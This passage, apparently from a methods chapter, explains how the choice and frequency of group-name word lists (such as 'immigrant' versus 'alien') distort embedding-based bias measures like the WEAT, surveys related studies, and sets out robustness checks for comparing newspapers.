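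The comparison list can also leave out names. Suppose R calls citizens "citizen" half the time, with a score of +0.06, and "taxpayer" the other half, with a score of +0.10. In the first case, a list with only "immigrant" and "citizen" gives R a difference of 0.02 − 0.06 = −0.04. With all the names weighted by usage, the difference is −0.064 − 0.08 = −0.144. The two errors add up because the list omits a hostile name for immigrants and a flattering name for citizens. If R's missing name for citizens scored lower than "citizen", the errors would partly cancel.

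Sometimes sources hardly name the comparison group, because writers seldom name a group they take for granted. Mendelsohn and colleagues considered comparing gay people with straight people in the New York Times, but found that "straight" and "heterosexual" occurred only in discussions of LGBTQ communities. The team used "American" and "Americans" instead and acknowledged that these were by no means neutral controls.

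### How often a name occurs

A list can mislead even with full coverage and reliable vectors, because a word's frequency affects where training places its vector. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) give the clearest demonstration from a comparison of sources in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*. They asked whether language on Twitter reveals how prejudiced an area is.

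They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 2010 to 2014 and assigned them to 214 US metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding of their own, so they trained a shared word2vec embedding on about a million tweets drawn equally from all areas. They then continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 of its tweets. They repeated this five times and averaged the results. They ran the WEAT in each area with the original test's African-American and European-American names and its pleasant and unpleasant words, leaving out names too rare for the shared embedding.

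The table gives the standardized association of the WEAT score with each of five other measures, under four sets of controls ("n.s." means not statistically significant). Implicit bias is the average result on the reaction-time test for race, and explicit bias is how much more warmly people say they feel towards white than Black Americans. Racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action come from surveys of white residents. Residential segregation is a standard index of how separately Black and white residents live.

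| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Black share of population | Black share of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 (n.s.) |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 (n.s.) |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.09 (n.s.) | −0.05 (n.s.) |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 (n.s.) | −0.08 (n.s.) |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 (n.s.) | −0.12 (n.s.) |

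All five associations were significant, both without controls and with the standard controls for poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region. The associations with the two bias measures were in the expected direction, but the other three were in the opposite direction. Areas where white residents expressed more racial resentment had less anti-Black bias according to the WEAT. A researcher who had looked only at the two bias measures might have concluded that the WEAT worked.

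The final column suggests why. "Black share of names" is the proportion of all the listed names in an area's tweets that were African-American names. Once the team controlled for it, none of the five associations was significant. In a preprint of the study, van Loon and colleagues add that this share and the Black share of the population each accounted for over half the variance in the other. African-American names were rare on Twitter in areas where few Black people lived, and WEAT scores indicated more hostility there.

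The proposed explanation is that people use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency. Rare names therefore end up nearer to unpleasant words, regardless of what anyone wrote about the people who have them.

Van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all of the correlations. This is convincing for implicit bias, where the correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.06, but less so for segregation, where it stayed at −0.12 in all three columns with controls and only lost significance. With 214 areas, an association of about 0.1 is hard to distinguish from zero. The broader warning holds, because the WEAT scores added little to what a simple count of names could have supplied.

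The same distortion would affect L and R. They refer to immigrants equally often, but "immigrant" is three times as common in L. If rare words end up closer to unpleasant ones, "immigrant" would score lower in R even if both sources used it in identical sentences. So when sources name a group differently, the measure can distort the score for a name on the list as well as miss the names that aren't on it.

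Experiments on Wikipedia confirm that frequency alone can produce a bias score. For *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023), Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues shuffled all the words in the English Wikipedia, so that each word kept its frequency but lost its context. A sound measure should find no bias there. Yet frequent words still scored as closer to the male words in both word2vec and GloVe, probably because the male words are more frequent (*he* occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and *she* 3.5 million).

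This complicates a result in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings* (Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues, 2022). The paper found that 774 of the 1,000 most frequent words in a GloVe embedding were closer to male words than to female ones, and took this as direct evidence that English treats men as the default. Some of the male lean may reflect that default, but shuffled text also produces one, so the count cannot separate the effect of what people wrote from the effect of the algorithm.

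The companion experiment in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* is closer to the problem of names. The team deleted random sentences containing *he* until the word occurred only 10,000 times, while *she* stayed almost as common as before. Random deletion makes a word rarer without systematically changing its contexts. In GloVe, *war* and *battle* could then look more female than *hostess*. Varying the frequency of *european* relative to *african*, and of *poor* relative to *rich*, produced similar distortions.

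The frequency of attribute words also affects the score. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved, for an idealized embedding, that a neutral word scores zero against two attribute words only if both occur equally often. *Man* and *woman* are about equally frequent in most corpora, but lists of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be, and the gap can differ between two newspapers.

None of the proposed remedies is complete. Van Loon and colleagues advise controlling for the relative frequency of the names, which works in a regression over 214 areas but not in a comparison of two newspapers. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing lists with similar average frequencies, or duplicating random documents until the frequencies match, and admit that this is hard with several words per list. Spliethöver and colleagues call duplication naive and avoided it to preserve the original signals in the text.

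Another approach rescales the whole embedding so that no direction dominates. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* reports that this cut the effect size in one test of racial bias in GloVe from 0.95 to 0.24. The dominant directions partly reflect word frequency, so the rescaling may be removing a frequency effect, but the paper did not test that.

A more direct solution is to give up the embedding and count. Valentini and colleagues tested a measure based on pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word *x* appears near two sets of names, A and B:

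bias = log( P(x | A) / P(x | B) )

If "criminal" makes up 2 in every 1,000 words near "alien" and 1 in every 1,000 near "immigrant", the score is log 2, however often the source uses either name. On shuffled text, the measure showed no clear dependence on frequency, though it skewed slightly male throughout. Any word in A counts as a match, so when a set has several names, each is weighted by how often it is used. But the measure counts only words that occur near the names. It doesn't account for the similarity between "felon" and "criminal", so it needs longer attribute lists, and its scores for rare words are noisy.

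### When a missing name exaggerates bias

In the example, leaving out "alien" makes R look friendlier than it is. Leaving out a favourable name makes a source look more hostile than it is. In the first case, a list containing only "alien" would give both sources a score of −0.10, which overstates the hostility by 0.036 in R and by 0.108 in L. The error is larger in L because L rarely uses the word.

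The ranking can also reverse. If L used "alien" almost only when quoting opponents of immigration, the word might score −0.18 in L and −0.10 in R. L would then rank as the more hostile source, based on a tenth of its references.

A missing name can also make a real gap look larger. Suppose L always writes "immigrant", with a score of +0.02. R writes "immigrant" in half its references, mostly in crime stories, with a score of −0.10, and "migrant" in the other half, with a score of 0. A list with only "immigrant" gives a gap of 0.12. Adding "migrant" to the list brings R's average to −0.05 and the gap to 0.07.

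One real case is the New York Times, where "homosexual" drifted towards unpleasant words while the LGBTQ terms as a whole drifted away from them. Mendelsohn and colleagues combined the terms into one vector, weighting each by its frequency. In 1986 the words nearest to that vector included *promiscuity* and *bestiality*, and in 2015 they included *equality* and *couples*.

Some of the drift in "homosexual" could be due to the word becoming rarer. But the team also used a measure without embeddings, which scored each name by the attitude implied by verbs that had it as their subject or object. Someone who "saved" a town, for example, scores well. By this measure too, the newspaper's attitude became more negative towards "homosexual" and more positive towards the LGBTQ terms as a whole. The evidence for "homosexual" is limited in later years, with only 39 usable cases in 2015, but it makes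 frequency less likely to be the whole explanation.

A researcher can often predict the direction of the error before training anything, because the hand-read sample used to measure coverage already contains the references that the list misses. Two readers who don't know which names are on the list can mark each reference as favourable, neutral or unfavourable. If the missed references are less favourable than the listed ones, the list will probably make the source look friendlier than it is. The opposite error is likely if they are more favourable. If the readers find no clear difference, the omission probably matters less, though the frequency of the listed names can still distort the comparison.

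## Testing how far the result depends on the list

A hand-read sample can suggest which way a list will err. Once the embeddings are trained, a researcher can also test the list directly by changing it and seeing whether the conclusion changes. In experiments on published lists, it often does.

### Where published lists come from

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and traced where each paper found its words. Many papers used more than one kind of source, so the counts of papers by source add up to more than 18.

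| Origin of the lists | Papers |
|---|---|
| Extracted from a corpus | 7 |
| Re-used from earlier bias research | 7 |
| Borrowed from psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| Picked by the researchers themselves | 5 |
| Adapted from dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Supplied or checked by crowdworkers | 2 |
| Taken from government population data | 2 |

Not all seven papers in the first row fitted a list to each source they measured. One took common identity terms from Wikipedia. Re-using a list has the advantage that other people have already tried it, but on other texts, where the words may have been more common or meant something else.

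Some lists had problems that were visible just from reading the words. A list for domestic work included *mom* and *mum*, so a test of whether a corpus links women with housework would partly compare words for women with other words for women. The WEAT's unpleasant words include *poverty* and *jail*, so a newspaper could score as hostile to immigrants just because it ran sympathetic stories about poor immigrants. Antoniak and Mimno also found lists that existed only in code, and for one paper they never found the full list.

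### Swapping one list for another

Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters with a hypothetical study of whether book reviews portray women more negatively in one genre than in another. They trained word2vec on 197,000 reviews of romance novels and, separately, on 136,000 reviews of history and biography, with 20 random resamples of each. Then they measured how close each of six published lists of female words was to the average vector of the unpleasant words.

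All six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the history and biography reviews. The difference between the two genres was large with some lists and not significant with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which earlier paper had supplied the list. Checking the lists on romance reviews first would not have revealed this problem.

Some of the six lists are better candidates than others. Four contain words such as *woman*, *she* and *daughter*. A fifth has *nun*, *heroine* and *businesswoman*, and the sixth has *baker*, *nanny* and *librarians*, which are jobs rather than names for women. Replacing *woman* with *nanny* changes what is being measured, and this accounts for some of the spread across the six lists. A fair test uses only lists that a careful researcher could defend as naming the same people.

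Antoniak and Mimno also looked at a method that needs its words in pairs, such as *man* with *woman* and *he* with *she*. It subtracts one vector from the other in each pair and looks for one direction that explains most of the differences. In New York Times articles, the gender pairs produced one dominant direction, which disappeared when the researchers shuffled the partners. With pairs for social class, such as *richest* and *poorest*, shuffling produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the original pairing did. The WEAT averages over each list, so pairing does not affect it. Anyone who uses the paired method for immigrants and citizens has to choose a partner for "alien", which has no obvious one.

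A list can also fail because it is too similar to the list it is compared with. Antoniak and Mimno drew a line from the average of one list to the average of the other, ranked the whole vocabulary along it, and measured how far apart the two lists' average ranks were, on a scale from 0 to 1. On a set of Wikipedia articles, career words against family words scored 0.93, and one pair of female and male lists scored 0.91. Surnames meant to stand for Black and white Americans scored 0.05, as might be expected when both lists included *Harris* and *Robinson*. "Immigrant" and "citizen" share no entries, but both appear in articles about visas and voting, so it is worth checking how well an embedding separates them before interpreting a small gap.

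Antoniak and Mimno had not released their code, so van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds* rewrote it from the published description and ran it on the same corpora. They again found that scores varied greatly among the lists of female words, and that shuffling pairs usually weakened the dominant direction. The paired method's tendency to work worse when the two lists were similar was less general than it had seemed. It appeared in the Wikipedia and New York Times texts but was almost absent or slightly reversed in the book reviews. Because the reproduction used the same texts and lists, it mainly rules out mistakes in the original code. The team also released a public toolkit that runs these tests on any word list and any embedding, using an ordinary personal computer.

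### Which parts of a score are repeatable

A score can depend on more than the list. In *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) separated three influences: the random numbers that start the training, the formula that turns vectors into a score, and the words. They trained 32 embeddings with word2vec and 32 with GloVe on each of three text collections (two Reddit forums and a set of Wikipedia articles), changing only the random start within each set of 32. Their gender words were 23 pairs, such as *father* and *mother*.

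The random start mattered least. For most words, scores from the 32 runs agreed with an intraclass correlation above 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 counts as poor. Scores agreed less for rare words. With word2vec on the Wikipedia articles, 0.01% of 10,000 common words fell below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary. But every run used the same documents. Resampling the documents is a harsher test, and it is what changed the neighbours of *abortion* so completely in the court opinions.

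The formulas agreed much less. One took the difference between two cosines, as the WEAT does. Another was similar but scaled the vectors differently, and the third counted how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours leaned male or female. For most words, the three formulas gave inconsistent scores across the 23 pairs. Scores from any two formulas still correlated at between 0.84 and 0.92, so the formulas probably agree better on broad patterns than on fine distinctions, such as a small gap between two newspapers.

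To test the words, Du and colleagues took six lists of eight words each from Caliskan and colleagues, on topics such as math, science and family, and asked whether the words in each list behaved alike. Their statistic was Cronbach's alpha. For a list of *t* words,

α = t / (t − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of each word's scores / variance of the words' total score)

Here the scores vary across the gender pairs. If the eight words' scores rise and fall together from one pair to the next, their total varies far more than the individual scores do, and α approaches 1. If the scores are unrelated, α is near 0. Most lists reached 0.7, the usual minimum. The eight math words formed a coherent list on the forum AskScience, but their α was low and erratic on AskHistorians. This is a good reason to compute α separately in each source.

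However, α is unsuitable for choosing group names. "Immigrant" and "alien" may well appear near different words, in which case a list with both will have a lower α than a list with "immigrant" and "immigrants". Dropping "alien" would then raise α but make the list worse. The statistic suits attribute words, and perhaps personal names, where each entry is meant to be another example of the same thing.

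### How much certainty a short list allows

*A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* argues that most published lists are too short to support the claims based on them. Its best-known evidence is a simulation with two groups of eight words and two sets of eight attributes. The researchers drew every cosine at random from the same distribution, so there was no bias to find. They picked out one sample with an effect size of 1.27 and reported that about 38% of 10,000 such samples had a score at least as extreme.

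The figure of 38% doesn't fit the set-up. With eight independent words on each side, an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction should occur in about 1% of samples. A figure of 38% would fit an effect size of about 0.5. So the simulation is poor evidence that large WEAT scores are common when there is no bias.

The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that figure. Even in the sample with an effect size of 1.27, the groups' underlying distances to the attribute sets barely differed. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.005 to 0.061 for the first set and from −0.03 to 0.009 for the second.

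The paper instead models the individual distances. For each group word, such as *muslim* or *priest*, the model estimates the average distance, with a range, to stereotypes about that group, stereotypes about other groups, neutral words about people, and unrelated neutral words. On the religion lists, in all three embeddings tested, the words for a religion were not systematically closer to stereotypes about that religion than to stereotypes about the others. Individual words varied a lot. The stereotype words nearest to *muslim* were mostly about Muslims, whereas the words nearest to *priest* were neutral words about people.

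The religion lists had only 11 stereotype words, three of which stood for Christians. With so few words, the ranges are wide enough to be consistent with either a real bias or none. The researchers judged differences by whether the ranges overlapped, which they admit is crude, because two ranges can overlap even when there is a clear difference.

They recommend longer lists. That is practical for attribute words, but a language has only so many names for immigrants.

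### Liberal and conservative news with four kinds of embedding

All these problems come together in the study that suggested the "immigrant" and "alien" example. Spliethöver and colleagues wanted to know which kind of embedding measures bias in the news most accurately. Their 520,798 articles, from 2010 to 2021, came from 19 liberal, 10 neutral and 18 conservative outlets, sorted by AllSides ratings. The liberal outlets supplied nearly twice as many articles as the conservative ones. The team trained or adapted separate embeddings for the liberal, neutral and conservative texts, using four methods:

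- The standard method was word2vec, trained from scratch.
- The frequency-agnostic method was also trained from scratch. During training, a second program tries to guess from each vector whether the word is rare or common, and the first program adjusts the vectors to make guessing harder.
- The fine-tuned method started from BERT, a language model that had already learned from a large amount of other text. The team trained it further on the news articles and then gave it each listed word without a sentence around it.
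- The decontextualized method also used BERT, but collected a vector for every occurrence of a word in the news articles and averaged them.

Before measuring bias, the researchers checked the embeddings with two standard tests, which contain pairs of words that people have rated for similarity. A good embedding should rank the pairs in roughly the same order as people do. The table gives the range of rank correlations across both tests and all three sets of articles. The other columns show the WEAT score for conservative texts minus the score for liberal texts.

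| Method | Match with human ratings | Gender gap | Ethnicity gap | Religion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.381 | 0.038 | −0.600 |
| Frequency-agnostic | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.131 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.396 | −0.182 | −0.431 |
| Decontextualized | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Spliethöver and colleagues expected every gap to be positive, but their paper is inconsistent on this point. They define a positive score as bias against women, African Americans or Muslims. They then predict that liberal texts will be biased against men, European Americans and Christians, and say that this should produce positive scores. By their own definition, those scores should be negative. If they had really expected positive liberal scores and negative conservative ones, the expected gap would have been negative, yet they treat a gap of +4 as perfect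 accuracy.

The word "positive" is most likely a slip. The definition of the scores and the accuracy measure both support this reading, as does the later discussion, where lower liberal scores are the expected result. On this reading, three of the twelve gaps were unexpected, including the −0.600 for religion. With the standard method, the liberal texts scored 0.301 and the conservative texts −0.298, so Islam appeared closer to unpleasant words in the liberal texts. If "positive" is correct, the other nine gaps were the unexpected ones.

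The team suspected that the negative gaps arose partly because stereotypes were expressed too implicitly for a word list to detect and because outlets used different names for the same group. They did not test either explanation, and they proposed adapting the lists to each set of articles as a future improvement.

Poor embeddings explain the negative gaps better than missing names do. All three gaps come from the two methods that matched human similarity ratings least well. The standard embeddings barely matched those ratings, so there is little reason to trust what they indicate about Islam. The other two methods used the same lists on the same articles, and neither produced a negative gap. If missing names had reversed the religion result, those two methods should have shown the reversal too.

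It is less clear why the standard embeddings were so poor. Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that there was too little text, but their smallest set had 89,675 articles, and Antoniak and Mimno got a recognizable gender direction from word2vec with 8,888 New York Times articles. Something may have gone wrong in the training that more text might not have fixed.

Missing names may still be why the gaps were so small with the better methods, but there are many other possible reasons. One is that both BERT methods start from the same pretrained model, which could make liberal and conservative embeddings look more alike than the articles are. That doesn't apply to the frequency-agnostic method, though, and its religion gap was only 0.015.

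The premise could also be wrong. The psychology research mostly concerned people's attitudes, and a news outlet's articles may not reflect the attitudes of its readers. Some of that research found that liberals value equality, which suggests that liberal scores should be near zero rather than show a bias against men or Christians. Spliethöver and colleagues thought the premise was unlikely to be wrong, based on the literature and their own reading of sample articles.

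Implicit bias is hard to rule out, and explicit text poses a related problem: an outlet that often reports attacks on Muslims will put words for Islam near words for violence, however sympathetic its reports are. Embeddings may also suit some groups better than others. In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) found that embeddings matched survey answers much more closely for gender than for race. Gender is also the only category in the news study where all four gaps had the expected sign.

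With the same articles and word lists, changing the embedding method moved the WEAT score by an average of 0.84, more than the largest gap between texts from conservative and liberal outlets. To test whether different names for the same group explain the gaps, a researcher would have to keep one good embedding method, change only the lists, and see whether the gaps change.

### How a group's name affects tests of language models

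Researchers now also test language models such as chatbots for bias, usually by prompting them instead of examining word vectors. These tests also depend on wording. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) studied Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed in cities with many migrant communities and borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and English. They gave seven models a mixed list of Straattaal and standard Dutch words, along with two first names, one common among people with a migration background and one not. Each model had to assign every word to one of the names. A score of 1 means every choice followed the stereotype, and 0 means no preference.

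All seven models leaned towards the stereotype, with scores from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the team also named the language varieties and ethnic backgrounds in the prompt, the score rose by 0.36 on average, though the words and names to be matched stayed the same. In a study of German dialects that Oldenhof and colleagues describe, Bui and colleagues (2025) likewise found stronger stereotypes when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples of it.

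When 40 people did a similar task, the labels made no difference. Their average score was already 0.84, which left little room for it to rise, so this doesn't show that people are unaffected by labels. These experiments also added a label where there had been none, rather than replacing one name for a group with another, so they support the case about "immigrant" and "alien" only by analogy.

*WinoQueer-NL* (2026), another test of Dutch models, shows that an average over several labels can hide large differences between them. The models' weighted average was 50.5%, close to the neutral score of 50%, but sentences about transgender people averaged 88% and sentences with the label "queer" averaged 19%. One model scored 37% overall and 90% for transgender people. Someone who saw only the overall average would have concluded that the models were close to unbiased. The labels refer to different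 people, so the gaps between them are not purely effects of naming.

### Running the test

Once the embeddings exist, a researcher comparing two newspapers can test in an afternoon how far the result depends on the word list, because changing the list usually requires no retraining. A change that alters the text, such as joining "illegal immigrant" into one unit, does require retraining, so it is best to decide on such changes before training.

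Before computing any score, the researcher writes down several defensible lists. This prevents anyone from trying many lists and keeping the one with the most interesting result. Every name on the lists should refer to the group as the researcher defined it for the hand-read sample. The lists might include the one that earlier studies used, a short one with only the most common names, and a full one with every name found in the sample that is frequent enough to have a reliable vector. The researcher then uses the sample to measure each list's coverage in each newspaper.

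Take newspapers A and B from the coverage example, with "illegal immigrant" joined and "alien" standing for "illegal alien" as well. Suppose that s, the closeness to pleasant words minus the closeness to unpleasant ones, has these invented values:

| Name | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| "immigrant" | +0.03 | +0.04 |
| "migrant" | +0.01 | 0 |
| "illegal immigrant" | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| "alien" | not used | −0.09 |

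Four lists of increasing length give the following gaps when each name is weighted by its usage share. The intervals, also invented, come from the resampling step described below.

| List | Coverage in A | Coverage in B | B minus A | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "immigrant" | 50% | 20% | +0.010 | −0.011 to +0.031 |
| the same plus "migrant" | 80% | 38% | −0.001 | −0.022 to +0.020 |
| the same plus "illegal immigrant" | 82% | 66% | −0.034 | −0.057 to −0.011 |
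| the same plus "alien" | 82% | 82% | −0.049 | −0.074 to −0.024 |

B comes out slightly ahead of A with the shortest list and clearly behind with the longest. Coverage gives a reason, independent of the scores, to prefer one list, so it would be wrong to average the four gaps or weight them equally. Under the 10-point rule, the first two lists fail, the third needs a larger sample, and the fourth passes. The researcher should report the result from the fourth list as the main one and show the others beside it.

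The researcher next drops one name at a time from the main list and recomputes the gap. It is −0.063 without "migrant", −0.057 without "immigrant", −0.034 without "illegal immigrant", and the same without "alien". B stays behind A each time, so the ranking doesn't depend on any single name. If removing "alien" had reversed the ranking, the difference between the newspapers would have come largely from how B used that name. The researcher would then have needed to read those passages, but the reversal would not have been a reason to discard the word.

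Attribute lists need the same testing, and they are usually long enough for a more thorough version, such as the one *Bias Silhouette Analysis* (2021) describes. A program picks a few words at random from a list, computes the score, adds a few more, computes it again, and continues until it has used the whole list. It repeats this 100 times and plots the highest and lowest score at each length. If the band between them is narrow, the score doesn't depend much on which words are included.

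A narrow band of scores doesn't prove that a measure is good, however. Of the three measures the study tested, the one with the steadiest scores was the worst at separating an embedding thought to be biased from one thought to be fairly unbiased.

The next step is to resample the texts, which is slow because every round retrains the embedding for both newspapers. For each newspaper, a round draws whole articles at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original collection. It then retrains the embedding with a new random start and rescores every list. Twenty rounds therefore take forty training runs. If the gap for the main list has a standard deviation of 0.012 across the rounds, an approximate 95% interval is ±0.025 (2.09 × 0.012). The factor is 2.09 rather than the usual 1.96 because twenty rounds give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval covers chance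 variation in the training and in which articles the collection contains, but not the effect of names missing from the list.

The size of a gap needs more caution than its direction. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) proves that the highest and lowest scores a single word can get depend on how far apart the attribute words lie in the embedding. A score of −0.05 may therefore mean more in one newspaper than in another. One check is to express each score as a share of the largest possible value in its embedding and see whether B is still behind A. Another is to repeat the comparison with the effect size and with a count-based measure, because different formulas can give different results.

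With more than two sources, a full ranking will rarely stay the same through all these checks. Ten newspapers form 45 pairs, and many will be too close to separate. It is more useful to report which pairs keep the same order under every list that passes the coverage rule, whichever word is dropped, and in at least 95% of the resamples. The 95% threshold needs at least a hundred resamples, because with only twenty, a single reversal uses up the 5% allowance.

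If two lists both have adequate coverage but rank the newspapers differently, the study cannot support a ranking. The useful result is which name causes the disagreement and how each newspaper uses that name. Readers can check this only if the study publishes every list in full, as plain text, next to the scores from that list.

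## Deciding which names refer to the same group

The lists in the last example treated "immigrant", "migrant", "illegal immigrant" and "alien" as names for the same people. A researcher needs to check this before pooling the names. If they refer to different people, a combined score measures both whom a newspaper writes about and how it portrays them.

### Denotation and connotation

A word's denotation is the people or things it refers to, and its connotation is the attitude or associations it also carries. In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) base this distinction on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's 1892 argument that an expression has both a reference and a sense, which is the way it presents what it refers to. They adapt his argument by comparing "Undocumented workers are undocumented workers" with "Undocumented workers are illegal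 aliens". If both names refer to the same people, the two sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances. But the first is uninformative and the second could start an argument, so meaning must include more than reference.

One possible test of whether two names refer to the same group is to swap one for the other and ask whether a true sentence could become false. Webson and colleagues point out that replacing "undocumented immigrant" with "illegal alien" doesn't change whether a sentence is true, but calling a cafe "terrible" instead of "great" does. The test doesn't work inside quotations, because if a senator said "illegal aliens", it would be false to report that the senator said "undocumented workers".

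"Undocumented worker" and "illegal alien" don't refer to exactly the same group. A child or a retired person living in the US without authorization can be an "illegal alien" but isn't an "undocumented worker". Newspapers may use both names loosely enough that the difference doesn't matter, but a researcher would have to check the articles to know.

### Immigration terms in law and in everyday use

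Section 1101(a) of *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality* of the U.S. Code defines "alien" and "immigrant". Paragraph 3 defines an alien as "any person not a citizen or national of the United States". Paragraph 15 defines an immigrant as any alien who is not in one of the listed "nonimmigrant" classes, which include diplomats, tourists, students and temporary workers. So in law every immigrant is an alien, but some aliens, such as tourists, are not immigrants.

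Everyday use is different, mainly because people go on calling someone an immigrant after that person becomes a citizen. Kurdi, Okura and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive underpinnings and ecological correlates of implicit bias against non-Americans*, describe more than 46 million US residents born abroad as immigrants. The statute divides the same people up differently:

| Residents born abroad | Approximate number | "Alien" in the statute | "Immigrant" in the statute |
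|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalized citizens | 21 million | no | no |
| Permanent residents | 12 million | yes | yes |
| People without legal status | 11 million | yes | usually |
| Temporary residents, such as students | 2 million | yes | no |

Nearly half the people called immigrants in everyday English are therefore not aliens. If one newspaper writes "immigrant" in a story about a naturalized shopkeeper and another writes "alien" in a story about a deportation, the two words refer to different people.

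"Refugee" overlaps with both terms. Paragraph 42 covers people outside their own country who cannot or will not return because of persecution, or a well-founded fear of it, on account of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Many such people have never been to the US. The definitions don't include "asylum seeker", which usually means someone who has asked for protection on these grounds and is waiting for an answer. One newspaper might call an asylum seeker who crossed the border without permission an "illegal alien", while another might use "asylum seeker". Only "asylum seeker" would fit someone who arrived on a valid visa and then applied.

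"Illegal alien" isn't on the list either, but an information sheet from the State of North Dakota gives it as the former name for an "undocumented individual". The sheet applies the newer name both to people who entered without permission and to people who entered legally and then failed to leave. This is good evidence that the two names refer to the same group, at least for one state government.

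Sources define "migrant" much less consistently. Washington State University's *Terms and Definitions* uses it for someone who has come to live in the US without authorization, and "immigrant" for someone with a green card, the permit for permanent residence. The North Dakota sheet describes migrant workers as people who work too far from their permanent home to return there, which could include US citizens. Pooling "migrant" with "immigrant" could therefore combine people with and without legal status in one source and add American farm workers in another.

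People who argue about "illegal" and "undocumented" mostly agree on whom they are describing. Merolla, Ramakrishnan and Haynes (2013), in *"Illegal," "Undocumented," or "Unauthorized"*, quote a Washington Times editorial that defends "illegal" as accurate because the immigrants did not go through the legal process for entry. They also quote the researchers Bean and Lowell, who reject both words. Bean and Lowell argue that "undocumented" doesn't fit because many of these immigrants have documents, though usually counterfeit ones, and that "illegal" doesn't quite fit because hiring them was legal until 1986 and the government has not systematically enforced the ban since. This dispute is about how to describe the group, so it is no reason to treat the names as referring to different groups.

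Readers may have a different group in mind, however. *Cultural stereotypes drive negative perceptions of undocumented immigrants*, from UChicago News, describes experiments by the sociologist René Flores in which people guessed an immigrant's legal status from a short description. They were more likely to think gardeners and nannies were undocumented than people in white-collar jobs. When the description included a crime such as rape or murder, they consistently assumed the person was in the country illegally. If writers guess the same way, some of the people a newspaper calls "illegal immigrants" will have legal status.

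### Other senses and coded names

Some uses of a name don't refer to people, but they still affect the word's single vector, as when "alien" means a visitor from space. Suppose 60% of a newspaper's uses of "alien" refer to foreigners, with a score of −0.10, and 40% come from film reviews and astronomy stories, with a score of −0.02. The combined vector would score about −0.068, understating the hostility toward foreigners by about a third. Joining "illegal alien" into one unit avoids the problem for that phrase, but uses of "alien" on its own still need to be sorted.

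Words are harder to sort when writers intend the second meaning to go unnoticed. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 300 dog whistles, which it defines as expressions that convey one meaning to a broad audience and another, often hateful, to a narrow in-group. A word list can't distinguish the usual use of "soy", for a food, from the use described in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), which implies that someone is liberal and therefore weak and effeminate.

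Many coded phrases do not refer to people. *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), a study of Reddit, includes "secure the border", "press 2 for spanish" and "illegal aliens" in its list of dog whistles for Hispanic people. Of these, only "illegal aliens" refers to people, so only it could be a target word. The other two may show how a writer feels about Hispanic people, but they are part of the context that a bias measure is supposed to detect.

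The study also lists "illegal aliens" as a dog whistle for Hispanic people and "foreigner" as one for Asian people. Literally, "illegal aliens" refers to legal status and includes people of any ethnicity. The coded reading has some basis, since Merolla and colleagues cite experiments in which US voters pictured an "illegal immigrant" as Mexican by default. Lists like these are useful for finding posts to read, but a researcher who used "illegal aliens" as a target word for Hispanic people would measure attitudes to unauthorized immigration and report them as attitudes to an ethnic group.

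Language models can help decide which names refer to the same group. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues found that GPT-3, an early model, recognized some types of dog whistle much better than others. According to *IYKYK* (2025), which tests models on extremist slang, GPT-3 did better when the prompt defined "dog whistle". In *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), models judged whether Chinese online reviews contained coded language. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms, a small Qwen model raised the fewest false alarms, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance. Current models are stronger than any of these, but they still trade misses against false alarms. That trade-off can also differ between newspapers, so a researcher has to check a model's answers against human readers separately for each source.

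### Separating denotation from connotation automatically

Webson and colleagues trained a neural network to split each word2vec vector into two, one meant to keep only denotation and the other only connotation. Before making the original vectors, they joined phrases such as "illegal aliens" into single units.

For connotation, the training text had political labels. Sentences from the Congressional Record of 1981 to 2011 carried the speaker's party, and sentences from 383 news outlets carried the outlet's leaning. For denotation, some versions used the bill under discussion (1,029 bills) or its policy topic (41 topics). The training then worked as follows:

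1. Two converters turn each original vector into a denotation vector and a connotation vector.
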